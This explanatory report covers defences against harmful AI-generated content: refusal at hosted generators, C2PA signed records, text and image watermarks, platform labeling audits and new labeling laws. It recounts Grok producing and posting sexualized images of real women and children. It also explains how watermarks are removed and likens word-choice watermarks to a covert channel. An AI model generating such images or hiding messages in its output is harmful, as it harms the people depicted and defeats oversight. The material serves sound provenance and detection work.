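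### Blocking at a hosted generator

A company that runs an image model on its own servers is much better able to prevent harmful images. The user can't alter the safety check, and the company can examine the written request, any uploaded photo and the finished picture. The request "Take off her clothes", together with a photo of a real person, is far better evidence of harm than the resulting image alone. The company can refuse the request before the image exists and ban people who keep trying.

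The controversy over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed what happens when such a gate is too permissive. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photos of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to put them in bikinis or undress them. Grok posted many of the results publicly under the original photos. The same company generated and published the images, so no phone had to send them, and a scanner on the user's device would have had only a short text request to examine.

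The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many were edits of real people's photos, so the number of victims is unknown. The estimate is still the best indication of how many such images one popular service can add when it both generates images and gives users an audience for them. No comparable count exists for images that people make at home with open models and share in private chats, because no company has a record of them.

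On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the volume and made users easier to identify, but it didn't make the images less harmful. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reporters then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images. The block covered only one route to the model, much as a sandbox can restrict an agent's shell commands but not its web tool.

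When a hosted service refuses a request, some users will turn to an open model or a website that specializes in fake nudes. Others won't, because finding and setting up such tools takes effort, and many of the people who typed a one-line request under a stranger's photo were probably acting on impulse. Blocking at popular generators can therefore prevent a lot of harm, even though a determined person can get around it. That person's victims have to rely on measures that apply after the image leaves the device, such as a platform's duty to remove it or a mark that identifies it as generated.

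## Marks that travel with the artifact: signed metadata and watermarks

A provenance mark shows where an artifact came from, but it doesn't stop the artifact from leaving a device. A generated political picture that its maker shares as a joke would leave with its mark attached. The mark becomes useful only after the picture has been copied several times and a stranger wonders whether the picture is real, and only if the stranger's software checks for the mark and can read it.

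Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the picture. It can hold a lot of detail, but anyone can delete it. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the pixels or words. It holds much less, often only the fact that a particular company's model was involved, but it can stay in the content when someone takes a screenshot or copies a paragraph.

### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The metadata records are known publicly as Content Credentials. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that the coalition had more than 6,000 member organizations and affiliates in early 2026.

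When an image generator that follows the standard makes the political picture, it also writes several short statements called assertions. One might name the program, and another might record that an AI model made the image. A further assertion holds an ordinary hash of the picture rather than a perceptual one, because the hash is meant to detect any alteration.

The generator then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a document called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key that only the company should hold. Changing any assertion changes its hash, and the signature then fails, according to imgkey's unofficial guide, *C2PA manifest structure*. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which goes into the picture's file.

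If someone later crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second manifest containing a description of the crop, a hash of the cropped version and the editor's own signature. It keeps the first manifest as part of the history. C2PA advises developers to add manifests as rarely as possible, since signing takes work and a long chain is harder to check. If only the record changes, for instance because a photographer removes the location, the editor can add a lighter "update" manifest.

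To verify the file, a reader's software recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It checks the signature, then who vouches for the signer. C2PA uses certification authorities, as the web does. An authority confirms a company's identity and issues a credential that the company can't alter, and the reader's software looks for that authority on a list of trusted authorities.

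If all of this succeeds, the reader knows that a particular company signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The statements in it may still be false, because a false statement can carry a valid signature.

Deleting the manifest takes no skill and often happens by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. The picture then shows no sign that it ever had a manifest. A publisher can prepare for this by storing a copy of the manifest in an online registry, along with a perceptual fingerprint or a watermark that identifies the picture. Software can then look up the stripped picture and recover its manifest, as imgkey's *How Content Credentials work* describes. However, this matching is less exact than comparing hashes, and someone who wants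 the picture to pass as real is unlikely to have registered it.

OpenAI therefore puts both kinds of mark on its images. They fail under different conditions:

| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Watermark in the pixels |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives and verifies | Survives |
| Someone crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | Survives, with a new entry | Usually survives |
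| A website resizes it without supporting C2PA | Disappears or fails the check | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Disappears | Often survives |

### Phones that sign photographs

A signed record can also show that a picture came from a camera, which makes deception harder. Someone passing off a generated picture as a signed photo has to get a valid signature on it. To pass it off as an unmarked photo, they only have to delete the record that marks it as generated.

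Human rights groups wanted such tools long before image generators were good. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that colleagues at the organization WITNESS began building them about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake.

Google's Pixel phones sign photos under the C2PA standard, and their camera app has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* showed that a generated picture could still pass the C2PA check as an unedited Pixel photo. This is possible because the scheme relies on protections that the phone's own user may be able to defeat.

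Apple's answer, announced in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro, is to trust less of the phone. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the pixel data at the camera sensor. Apple's sealed cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, then develops the data into a normal photo and signs the result with Apple's key. This should give an altered camera app less opportunity to substitute a different picture.

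The photo has to leave the phone to get its final signature, so this proof of origin requires egress. Developers quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. They also raised the older problem that someone can photograph a fake displayed on a screen. The sensor then correctly signs the light that reached it. According to The News International's *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (2026), the mode is optional and works only with the main camera, so most genuine iPhone photos will have no such signature.

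*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) concludes that people should not yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes purposes such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This seems right for a signature meant to show that a photo is genuine, since a forger could gain a lot from faking one. A record that an AI model made the picture is more believable, because few people have a reason to forge one except to discredit a real photo.

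### A watermark in the choice of words

Signed metadata suits files, and C2PA extended it to plain text documents in version 2.3 of the standard. But people mostly move text by copying a few paragraphs into an email or a web page, which leaves the metadata behind. A text watermark stays with the copied text because it is in the words themselves.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method, the green list. To choose each word (strictly, each token), a language model scores every word in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. The watermarking program feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a formula that puts half the vocabulary on a green list, with a different list for each word. It adds a small bonus, *δ*, to the score of every green word, and the model then draws as usual.

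If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to

*e*^*δ* / (*e*^*δ* + 1),

which is 65% when *δ* is about 0.62. When the model is already 99% sure of a word, the same bonus has almost no effect. Even if that word is off the list and every alternative is on it, the model still picks it about 98% of the time. A watermark of this kind therefore accumulates where the wording is free and nearly vanishes where it isn't.

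The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many words were on theirs. Ordinary text, written without the key, should score about half. With *g* green words among *T*, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − 0.5*T*) / √(0.25*T*).

The numerator is how many more green words appear than expected by chance, and the denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance. If the list covers a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary instead of half, *γT* replaces 0.5*T* and *γ*(1 − *γ*)*T* replaces 0.25*T*, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out.

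Here are two texts in which 65% of the words are green:

| | 200 words | 20 words |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Green words found | 130 | 13 |
| Green words expected by chance | 100 | 10 |
| Typical chance fluctuation | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| *z* | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Chance that an unmarked text scores at least this high | About 1 in 75,000 | About 1 in 8 |

The long text is almost certainly marked, but the short one's result could easily be a coincidence. The last row comes from counting coin tosses exactly. A bell curve gives a chance of about 1 in 11 for the short text, which is too low. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors that rely on *z* also raise more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. Putting each word on the list independently, instead of fixing the list's size, makes an exact test possible.

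For a share *s* of green words, the formula simplifies to *z* = (2*s* − 1)√*T*, so if the surplus over 50% is halved, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same *z*. If a student mixes the 200 marked words with 200 of their own, *z* for the whole essay falls from 4.2 to 3.0. If they instead rewrite the passage so that only 57.5% of the words are green, the detector needs 800 words to reach 4.2 again.

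A text watermark uses the same freedom in word choice that a model could use to hide a secret in its output. It is in effect a covert channel that the developer deliberately opens to carry a single fact.

### SynthID for text and images

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. The text version, which the company published in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidates for each word from the model's unaltered probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. Scores calculated from a key and the preceding words decide each match, and the winner goes into the text. A detector with the key can then check whether a passage's words have unusually high scores.

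Claude's watermark is a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from. To test the effect on quality, Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

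Anthropic concedes that some kinds of text give the method few choices of words in which to place a mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Most code has to be exact too, though its comments can carry a mark. If Claude corrects only the grammar in somebody's essay, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected.

Images are watermarked differently. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that slightly changes a finished picture and a decoder that looks for those changes. The encoder doesn't depend on how the picture was made, so other companies can use it with their own generators, and it can embed a short message suited to the purpose. Whoever runs the decoder has to decide what counts as a detection and when to give no answer.

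OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but has its own text watermark, textGrain. The Chinese news report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector that has the actual key can detect the shift. In some earlier methods, the key completely determined the choice, so a model could keep giving the same answer to the same question. textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key can remove.

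These marks are now widely used, partly because the EU's AI Act requires them. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports that the signal survives common edits such as compression and cropping. Google opened a detector to the public in October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognizes output from four companies, according to Rijo (2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models will follow soon, according to Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). For text, Google already marks most of what its models write, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. OpenAI's plan is more cautious (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

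| Company | Text | Images and other files | Who can check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Google | SynthID on most output | SynthID on most images, audio and video | Anyone, for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | textGrain by default in the EU only; business customers anywhere can switch it on | C2PA records and SynthID on images and audio | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and expert organizations, for text |
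| Anthropic | A version of SynthID on new models, worldwide | C2PA records on supported files | Anyone with a C2PA reader, for files; Anthropic promised a text detector in August |

Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google has let users remove the visible mark from generated content since August, while the invisible one stays. People who would never think to run a detector can still see a visible mark, but cropping can remove it.

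### What editing does to the signal

OpenAI's tests of textGrain, a text watermark, show that detection depends on the text's length and subject and drops quickly with editing. With the detector set to mistakenly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. In another test on 400-token texts, the detector caught 92% before editing. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced this to 66%, and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17%.

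The drop is steeper than the share of changed words would suggest. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, those three rates imply that the signal fell to about 73% of its original strength and then to about 37%, so changing 10% of the words removed about 27% of the signal. This makes sense because the key is combined with the preceding words, so changing one word also spoils the test for the words after it.

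Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 50 of which each consist of 400 tokens copied from ChatGPT in the EU, and detection works as well as it did on the psychology passages. The detector would flag about 48 of the copied essays and about 10 honest ones, so 83% of its flags would be right. If the 50 students first replaced a quarter of the words, it would flag eight or nine of the copied essays and the same ten honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

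Some of this weakness comes from textGrain's particular design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, consider a long text of *n* tokens in which only a fraction *n*^−*p* of the positions keep their watermark after editing, and in which the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks in proportion to *n*^−*q*. They prove that textGrain's mark remains detectable only if

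*p* + *q* < 1/2,

while two older methods need only 2*p* + *q* < 1. The conditions agree when *q* is zero, but when the model has less freedom to choose its words, textGrain needs more of the mark to survive. For example, with *q* = 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, the limits correspond to roughly 6% of positions for textGrain and 2.5% for the older methods. The proof concerns ever longer texts, so these percentages are only a guide. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy scheme that preserves just as much of the model's randomness and is still detectable where textGrain isn't, so a later version might avoid the loss.

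Earlier tests gave more encouraging results for long texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* tested watermarked text that people had heavily paraphrased, and the detector still found the mark after 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to keep some of the original phrases, which carry part of the signal. A social media post is too short for this to help.

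### Can anyone make a watermark that stays?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without noticeably damaging the content. They prove that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good answer and can make small random changes to it. These changes must often preserve the output's quality and be able, over many steps, to reach the full variety of good answers.

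A detector that flags only 1% of unmarked texts can't treat much more than 1% of all possible good answers as marked, or it would wrongly flag too much writing by people who never used the model. An attacker who keeps changing an answer for long enough, while keeping it good, will therefore end up with an unmarked one with a probability of about 99%. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three watermarks for language models and on others for models that handle images, and removed them all with only minor loss of quality.

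One reply is that an attacker who can judge and rewrite text this well could have written it without the watermarked model. Designers who prove that a mark can't be removed must assume that the attacker can't produce good text unaided. The reply is persuasive for a routine email, which any openly published model could write without a mark. It is less persuasive for work that only the best models can do, because improving the wording of a good answer is easier than finding one. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

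Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but says it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated after that. This may be fair for an essay that someone has rewritten sentence by sentence, but a program that rewrites a thousand fake product reviews overnight adds no human thought to them.

The better defense of watermarks is that most people won't try to remove them. The proof shows what a determined attacker can do to a text, but not how many people will try. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged. Someone who forwards the political picture because it made them laugh won't attack its watermark either.

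Even a limited mark needs a detector, which attackers can also use. Li warns that with unlimited access, someone could keep editing a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found the mark. OpenAI has restricted access to its text detector, though it publicly cites the risk of errors as the reason. Google lets anyone use its detector for images, video and audio but prohibits bulk queries. If only approved researchers can use a detector, however, the stranger looking at the political picture can't check it for a mark.

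### Why a clean result proves little

A detector may find no mark because a person made the artifact, or because the generator adds no marks or adds ones this detector can't read. The text may also be too short, or someone may have edited the mark out. OpenAI's public checker therefore treats a missing signal as inconclusive. The Next Web points out that the company's marks do nothing about pictures made with tools from less scrupulous developers.

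A clean scan is weak evidence that a picture was not generated. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are generated, 300 of those come from tools whose watermark the detector can read, and the detector finds the mark in 270. Of the 730 pictures that scan clean, 230 are generated, so a clean scan lowers the chance that a picture was generated from 50% to 32%. The detector would catch more generated output if more companies shared one watermark, but according to 樊, the main developers' text watermarks are incompatible, each with its own key and algorithm.

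A positive result is stronger evidence, but it shows less than most people would assume. Anthropic's mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if every idea is the human author's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that proofreading alone may trigger a detection. Signed records are similarly ambiguous. A C2PA record from Claude can mean that Claude made the picture or only that it processed one, so a hasty reader may take the credential on a genuine photo as proof that the photo is fake.

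### Refusing to export unmarked output

A gate could make marks more reliable by blocking generated output that lacks one. But this requires identifying which files are generated, and the gate can't distinguish an unmarked fake from an ordinary photo. Blocking every unmarked file would also stop old holiday pictures, scanned letters and anything from a camera that doesn't sign its files.

A more practical approach is for the operating system to label the model's output as it is produced, as in information-flow control. The label stays with the file as it moves around the device. When the user tries to share the file, the gate reads the label and requires a mark, so it never has to recognize a generated picture by its appearance.

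The gate could watermark images itself, since SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, and it could also attach a signed record. Text is harder to watermark because the mark has to be added while the model is choosing the words. The gate can therefore only look for a text watermark, and a suggested reply of 20 words is too short to check. For short messages, a signed statement from the gate would be far more useful. For example, the false homicide tip could have reached the Philadelphia police with a machine-readable note that an AI agent had submitted it, if their web form had accepted one.

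Software that could do the checking already exists. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, describes a service that takes a file and returns a structured answer, which can include whether the file has a valid C2PA record, who issued it and which model made the picture. A gate could read this answer automatically, but sending every picture to OpenAI before sharing it would itself be egress, and many users would object to it. The phone can check a C2PA signature locally, because this requires only public keys and a list of trusted authorities. A local watermark detector is riskier, because anyone could copy it from their own phone and test edits against it for as long as they liked, just as attackers could study a scanner for abuse images.

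How well such a rule works depends on who controls the machine that runs the model. A company that hosts its own generator has the strongest position, because it marks the picture on its servers and the user never holds an unmarked copy. An employer can come fairly close on laptops it manages if employees can't install other software. A phone maker could require marks from built-in models such as Gemini Nano on Android, where output already passes through a system service. It would struggle with an app that brings its own model, because the operating system can't easily distinguish a picture the app generated from one it downloaded or drew.

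The owner of a personal computer can switch off the watermark in an openly published model, just as they can leave out its safety filter, even if a law requires developers to ship the model with marking turned on.

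## What marks achieve after release

Suppose the person who made the political picture as a joke used a hosted generator that attaches both a signed record and a watermark. The marks help a stranger who sees the picture a week later only if the website where it ends up preserves or at least reads them and then shows a label, and the label changes what the stranger believes or does.

Some political pictures are never released because the generator refuses to make them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself. You can too* reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, OpenAI's Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures. Someone who gets a refusal can try another tool, which may add weaker marks or none.

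### Platforms that lose the mark or don't show it

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test in which the newspaper made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record, so viewers could not inspect it. Only YouTube displayed a notice. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it, and the wording, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI.

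That October, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test of how often platforms label generated content. It published 516 posts containing AI images or videos across five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

The publication repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results:

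| Platform | Share of AI content labeled |
| :- | :- |
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Both audits came before new laws took effect in August 2026, so platforms may be doing better now.

Many of the failures had ordinary causes. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from a standards body for news media, explains that Meta's generator recorded a picture's origin in a kind of photo metadata that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube ignored. Pinterest recognized C2PA records from OpenAI but not from Google, although both use the same standard. Indicator also found that saving a generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata, as could cropping.

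Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use a mark's data internally without showing it to users. Platforms mostly expect the person posting to declare that something is generated. The person who made a picture may well do so, but someone who downloads and reposts it may not know where it came from, or may prefer not to say.

### What labels do to readers

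A label shows how a picture was made, but readers still have to judge whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people distinguish between these two questions.

Researchers recruited 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and showed each of them 24 social media posts. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and within each half, six had generated images and six had images made by people. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every generated image, and for the last group the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the posts. All participants said whether they believed each claim.

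The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The changes in odds are rough, because they come from rounded coefficients in the published model:

| Kind of post | Effect of labels on the odds of a correct judgment |
| :- | :- |
| False claim, generated image | Up by about a quarter |
| True claim, generated image | Down by about a fifth |
| False claim, image made by a person | Down by about a seventh |
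| True claim, image made by a person | No detectable change |

People apparently took the label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, its absence as a sign that the claim was true, even in the group with mislabeled posts. For false claims with generated images, which is how the political picture spreads once people take it as real, the chance of a correct judgment rose from 82.1% without a label to 84.9% with one. The label therefore corrected about one in six of the readers who would otherwise have been wrong.

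The overall effect was slightly negative. The researchers measured how well people distinguished true claims from false ones with

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims a person believed, *F* is the share of false claims they believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a reader with no general tendency to believe or doubt, this is the difference between judging about 59% and about 58% of claims correctly. But the experiment used equal numbers of all four kinds of post. If most generated pictures in a real feed accompany false claims, labels will do more good there than they did in the study.

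A label could also fail if readers know that AI was involved but are persuaded anyway. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned people to be told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about its author.

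The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.11 points between the AI-label group and the unlabeled group, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the arguments' effect. Nearly everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the arguments were or whether they intended to share them.

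This result may be acceptable for the arguments in the study, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in them, and a sound argument should be just as persuasive whoever wrote it. The result is more worrying for the political picture, which might lower someone's opinion of a politician even if they know the scene never happened. However, the study tested only written arguments, so it is indirect evidence about pictures.

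The size of the effect varies across other experiments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. Half saw a text with an AI label and rated it less accurate, but the label had limited other effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which arguments were significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and another in which this difference almost disappeared because the messages matched the reader's personality.

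The audits and the first experiment together give a rough estimate of how much labeling the political picture helps. If 1,000 people see it, a label would lead about 28 more of them to recognize the claim as false. The average gain falls to 19 people on a platform that labels 67% of generated pictures, and to four on one that labels 14%. Even these figures are probably too high, since people scrolling through a feed are less likely to notice a label than participants who have to judge every post.

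### Pictures without a label

When a website puts warnings on some posts, people tend to find the remaining posts more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed false claims more when the claims came with unlabeled photos, which looks like the same effect.

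The implied truth effect doesn't appear everywhere. In the same experiment, true claims with unlabeled photos gained no credibility. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite effect, in which three ways to counter misinformation all made people more suspicious of authentic information. A feed with many labels might therefore lead some readers to trust the unlabeled posts and others to doubt everything.

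Viewers can reasonably trust unlabeled pictures somewhat more if the labeling is thorough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are generated. If the platform labels 67% of them, the generated share of the unlabeled pictures falls from 20% to about 8%. If it labels only 14%, the share falls to about 18%, so a missing label carries almost no information. Even perfect labeling would identify only generated pictures, so a real photo of a crowd could still have a caption that gives the wrong city and year.

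### What the law requires, and of whom

Until recently, all of this labeling was voluntary in Europe and the United States. The new laws divide the work among companies that make generators, companies that make cameras or phones, platforms and, in some cases, whoever publishes the picture.

The company that makes the generator has the most duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires it to put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market since December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

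A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, companies that sign the code must put both signed metadata and a watermark on pictures that people will see online, and must offer a free detector. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs nothing. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to this part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

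California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The legislature delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026, then amended it with SB 1000, which took effect on September 30. The law had applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it now applies to any generator that is publicly accessible in the state, with a temporary exemption for assistive technology, and no longer requires companies to offer a visible label. They must still embed a hidden disclosure and provide a free tool for checking it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

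Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes two further duties. From January 2027, websites may not knowingly offer downloads of generators that lack the hidden disclosure. This will make unmarked open models harder to find. From January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users include similar records in their photos, with the setting on by default.

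California's rules for platforms also start on January 1, 2027, and they address the failures found in the audits. They apply to social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), a platform must detect provenance data, show users clearly whether a picture is generated, and let them inspect the details. It may not knowingly strip the data if it is technically able to keep it. These duties apply only to marks that follow a widely adopted standard. On an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, the app on the recipient's phone would have to check for the marks.

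Article 50 has no equivalent rule for platforms. It does require "deployers", the people and organizations that use AI professionally, to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. A political party that posts the picture can't rely only on the generator's hidden marks, but a less obtrusive notice is enough if the picture is evidently satire. The joker has no duty because the Act excludes personal use, and the Commission gives sharing deepfakes on social media as an example.

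| Who | EU, Article 50 | California |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Maker of the generator | Machine-readable marks, since August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool, since August 2, 2026 |
| Website offering generators for download | No separate duty | No generators knowingly offered without the disclosure, from January 1, 2027 |
| Maker of the camera or phone | No duty for ordinary photos | Provenance records for photos, on by default, from January 1, 2028 |
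| Large platform | No duty merely for carrying a picture | Detect, show and preserve marks, from January 1, 2027 |
| Person or organization publishing the picture | Visible label on deepfakes, professional use only, since August 2, 2026 | No duty in this act |

China's labeling measures took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and cover both AI providers and the platforms that distribute content. Providers must add visible labels in many cases and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. People who post generated content must declare it, so in China the joker would have a duty too. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also approved labeling rules or are about to bring them into force, according to Indicator.

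The EU's and California's rules regulate the generator and the platform, both of which are easier to inspect than millions of private devices. Neither set of rules requires a phone to check a picture for marks before sending it.

### Harms that remain when everyone knows

A mark is more likely to help when the harm depends on people not knowing where the output came from. In 2023, a generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the stock market. If traders had known at once that the image was generated, they would have had no reason to sell. A voice message that imitates a relative in urgent need of money also stops working once the victim knows that a machine made it.

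The person shown in a fake intimate image may feel humiliated even if every viewer knows that it is fake and the sender never claimed it was real. A label may limit some of the consequences, for instance by stopping an employer from believing the picture, but it doesn't restore the person's control over how others see their body. Indicator has reported that people made synthetic videos mocking Renée Good after her death. Such videos can likewise hurt a grieving family without deceiving anyone.

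Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies if that is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark output. But the ban on using such systems applies only to deployers, so it doesn't appear to cover someone who makes a fake of a colleague for private amusement.

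The political picture falls between these cases. A label can correct the belief that the scene happened, but it may do little about the ridicule, which could be what damages the politician. In a democracy that is often as it should be, since mocking politicians is a normal part of politics and drawn cartoons do it too.

### Marks as evidence

The strongest case for marks is their use by journalists and platforms' removal teams, rather than by ordinary readers. These specialists can spend several minutes on one picture, try several detectors and compare the results with other evidence. They can also check for a mark that no platform displays. In five tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Google's Gemini recognized images from Google's own generator every time, even with the visible watermark removed. Five tests are too few to give a reliable success rate.

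The hidden disclosure that California requires states the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one. The last item should settle an ambiguity in some C2PA records, which leave unclear whether a system made a picture or processed it.

Suppose fifty accounts post an AI-generated political picture within an hour. If every copy has the same identifier, they all come from one generated file, and the earliest post is a good place to start looking for its source. If the accounts post fifty different versions that the same system made within a few minutes, someone may be running a coordinated campaign. The mark doesn't normally name the user, which protects people who make satire anonymously. To identify the user, investigators would need the AI company's records, and usually a legal basis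 for requesting them.

A platform can remove an intimate picture without knowing whether it is real, but a mark still helps by identifying the generator. Under the EU's ban, a company's liability can depend on whether it had adequate safeguards and corrected reported misuse. A hundred reported images with the same company's mark would be good evidence that its safeguards weren't working. Marks could also make such images easier to count, since counting the ones Grok produced required extrapolating from a sample. Generators built to make fake nudes are the least likely to add marks, so this evidence will mostly concern mainstream companies.

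All of this depends on working detectors, and many were missing when the laws took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 study with the human rights group WITNESS, in which seven of 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator. Some of these gaps may have closed since, because several companies were releasing detectors that summer.

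Companies that signed the EU's code have until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together. Until then, a journalist with an unlabeled picture may have to upload it to one company's tool after another.
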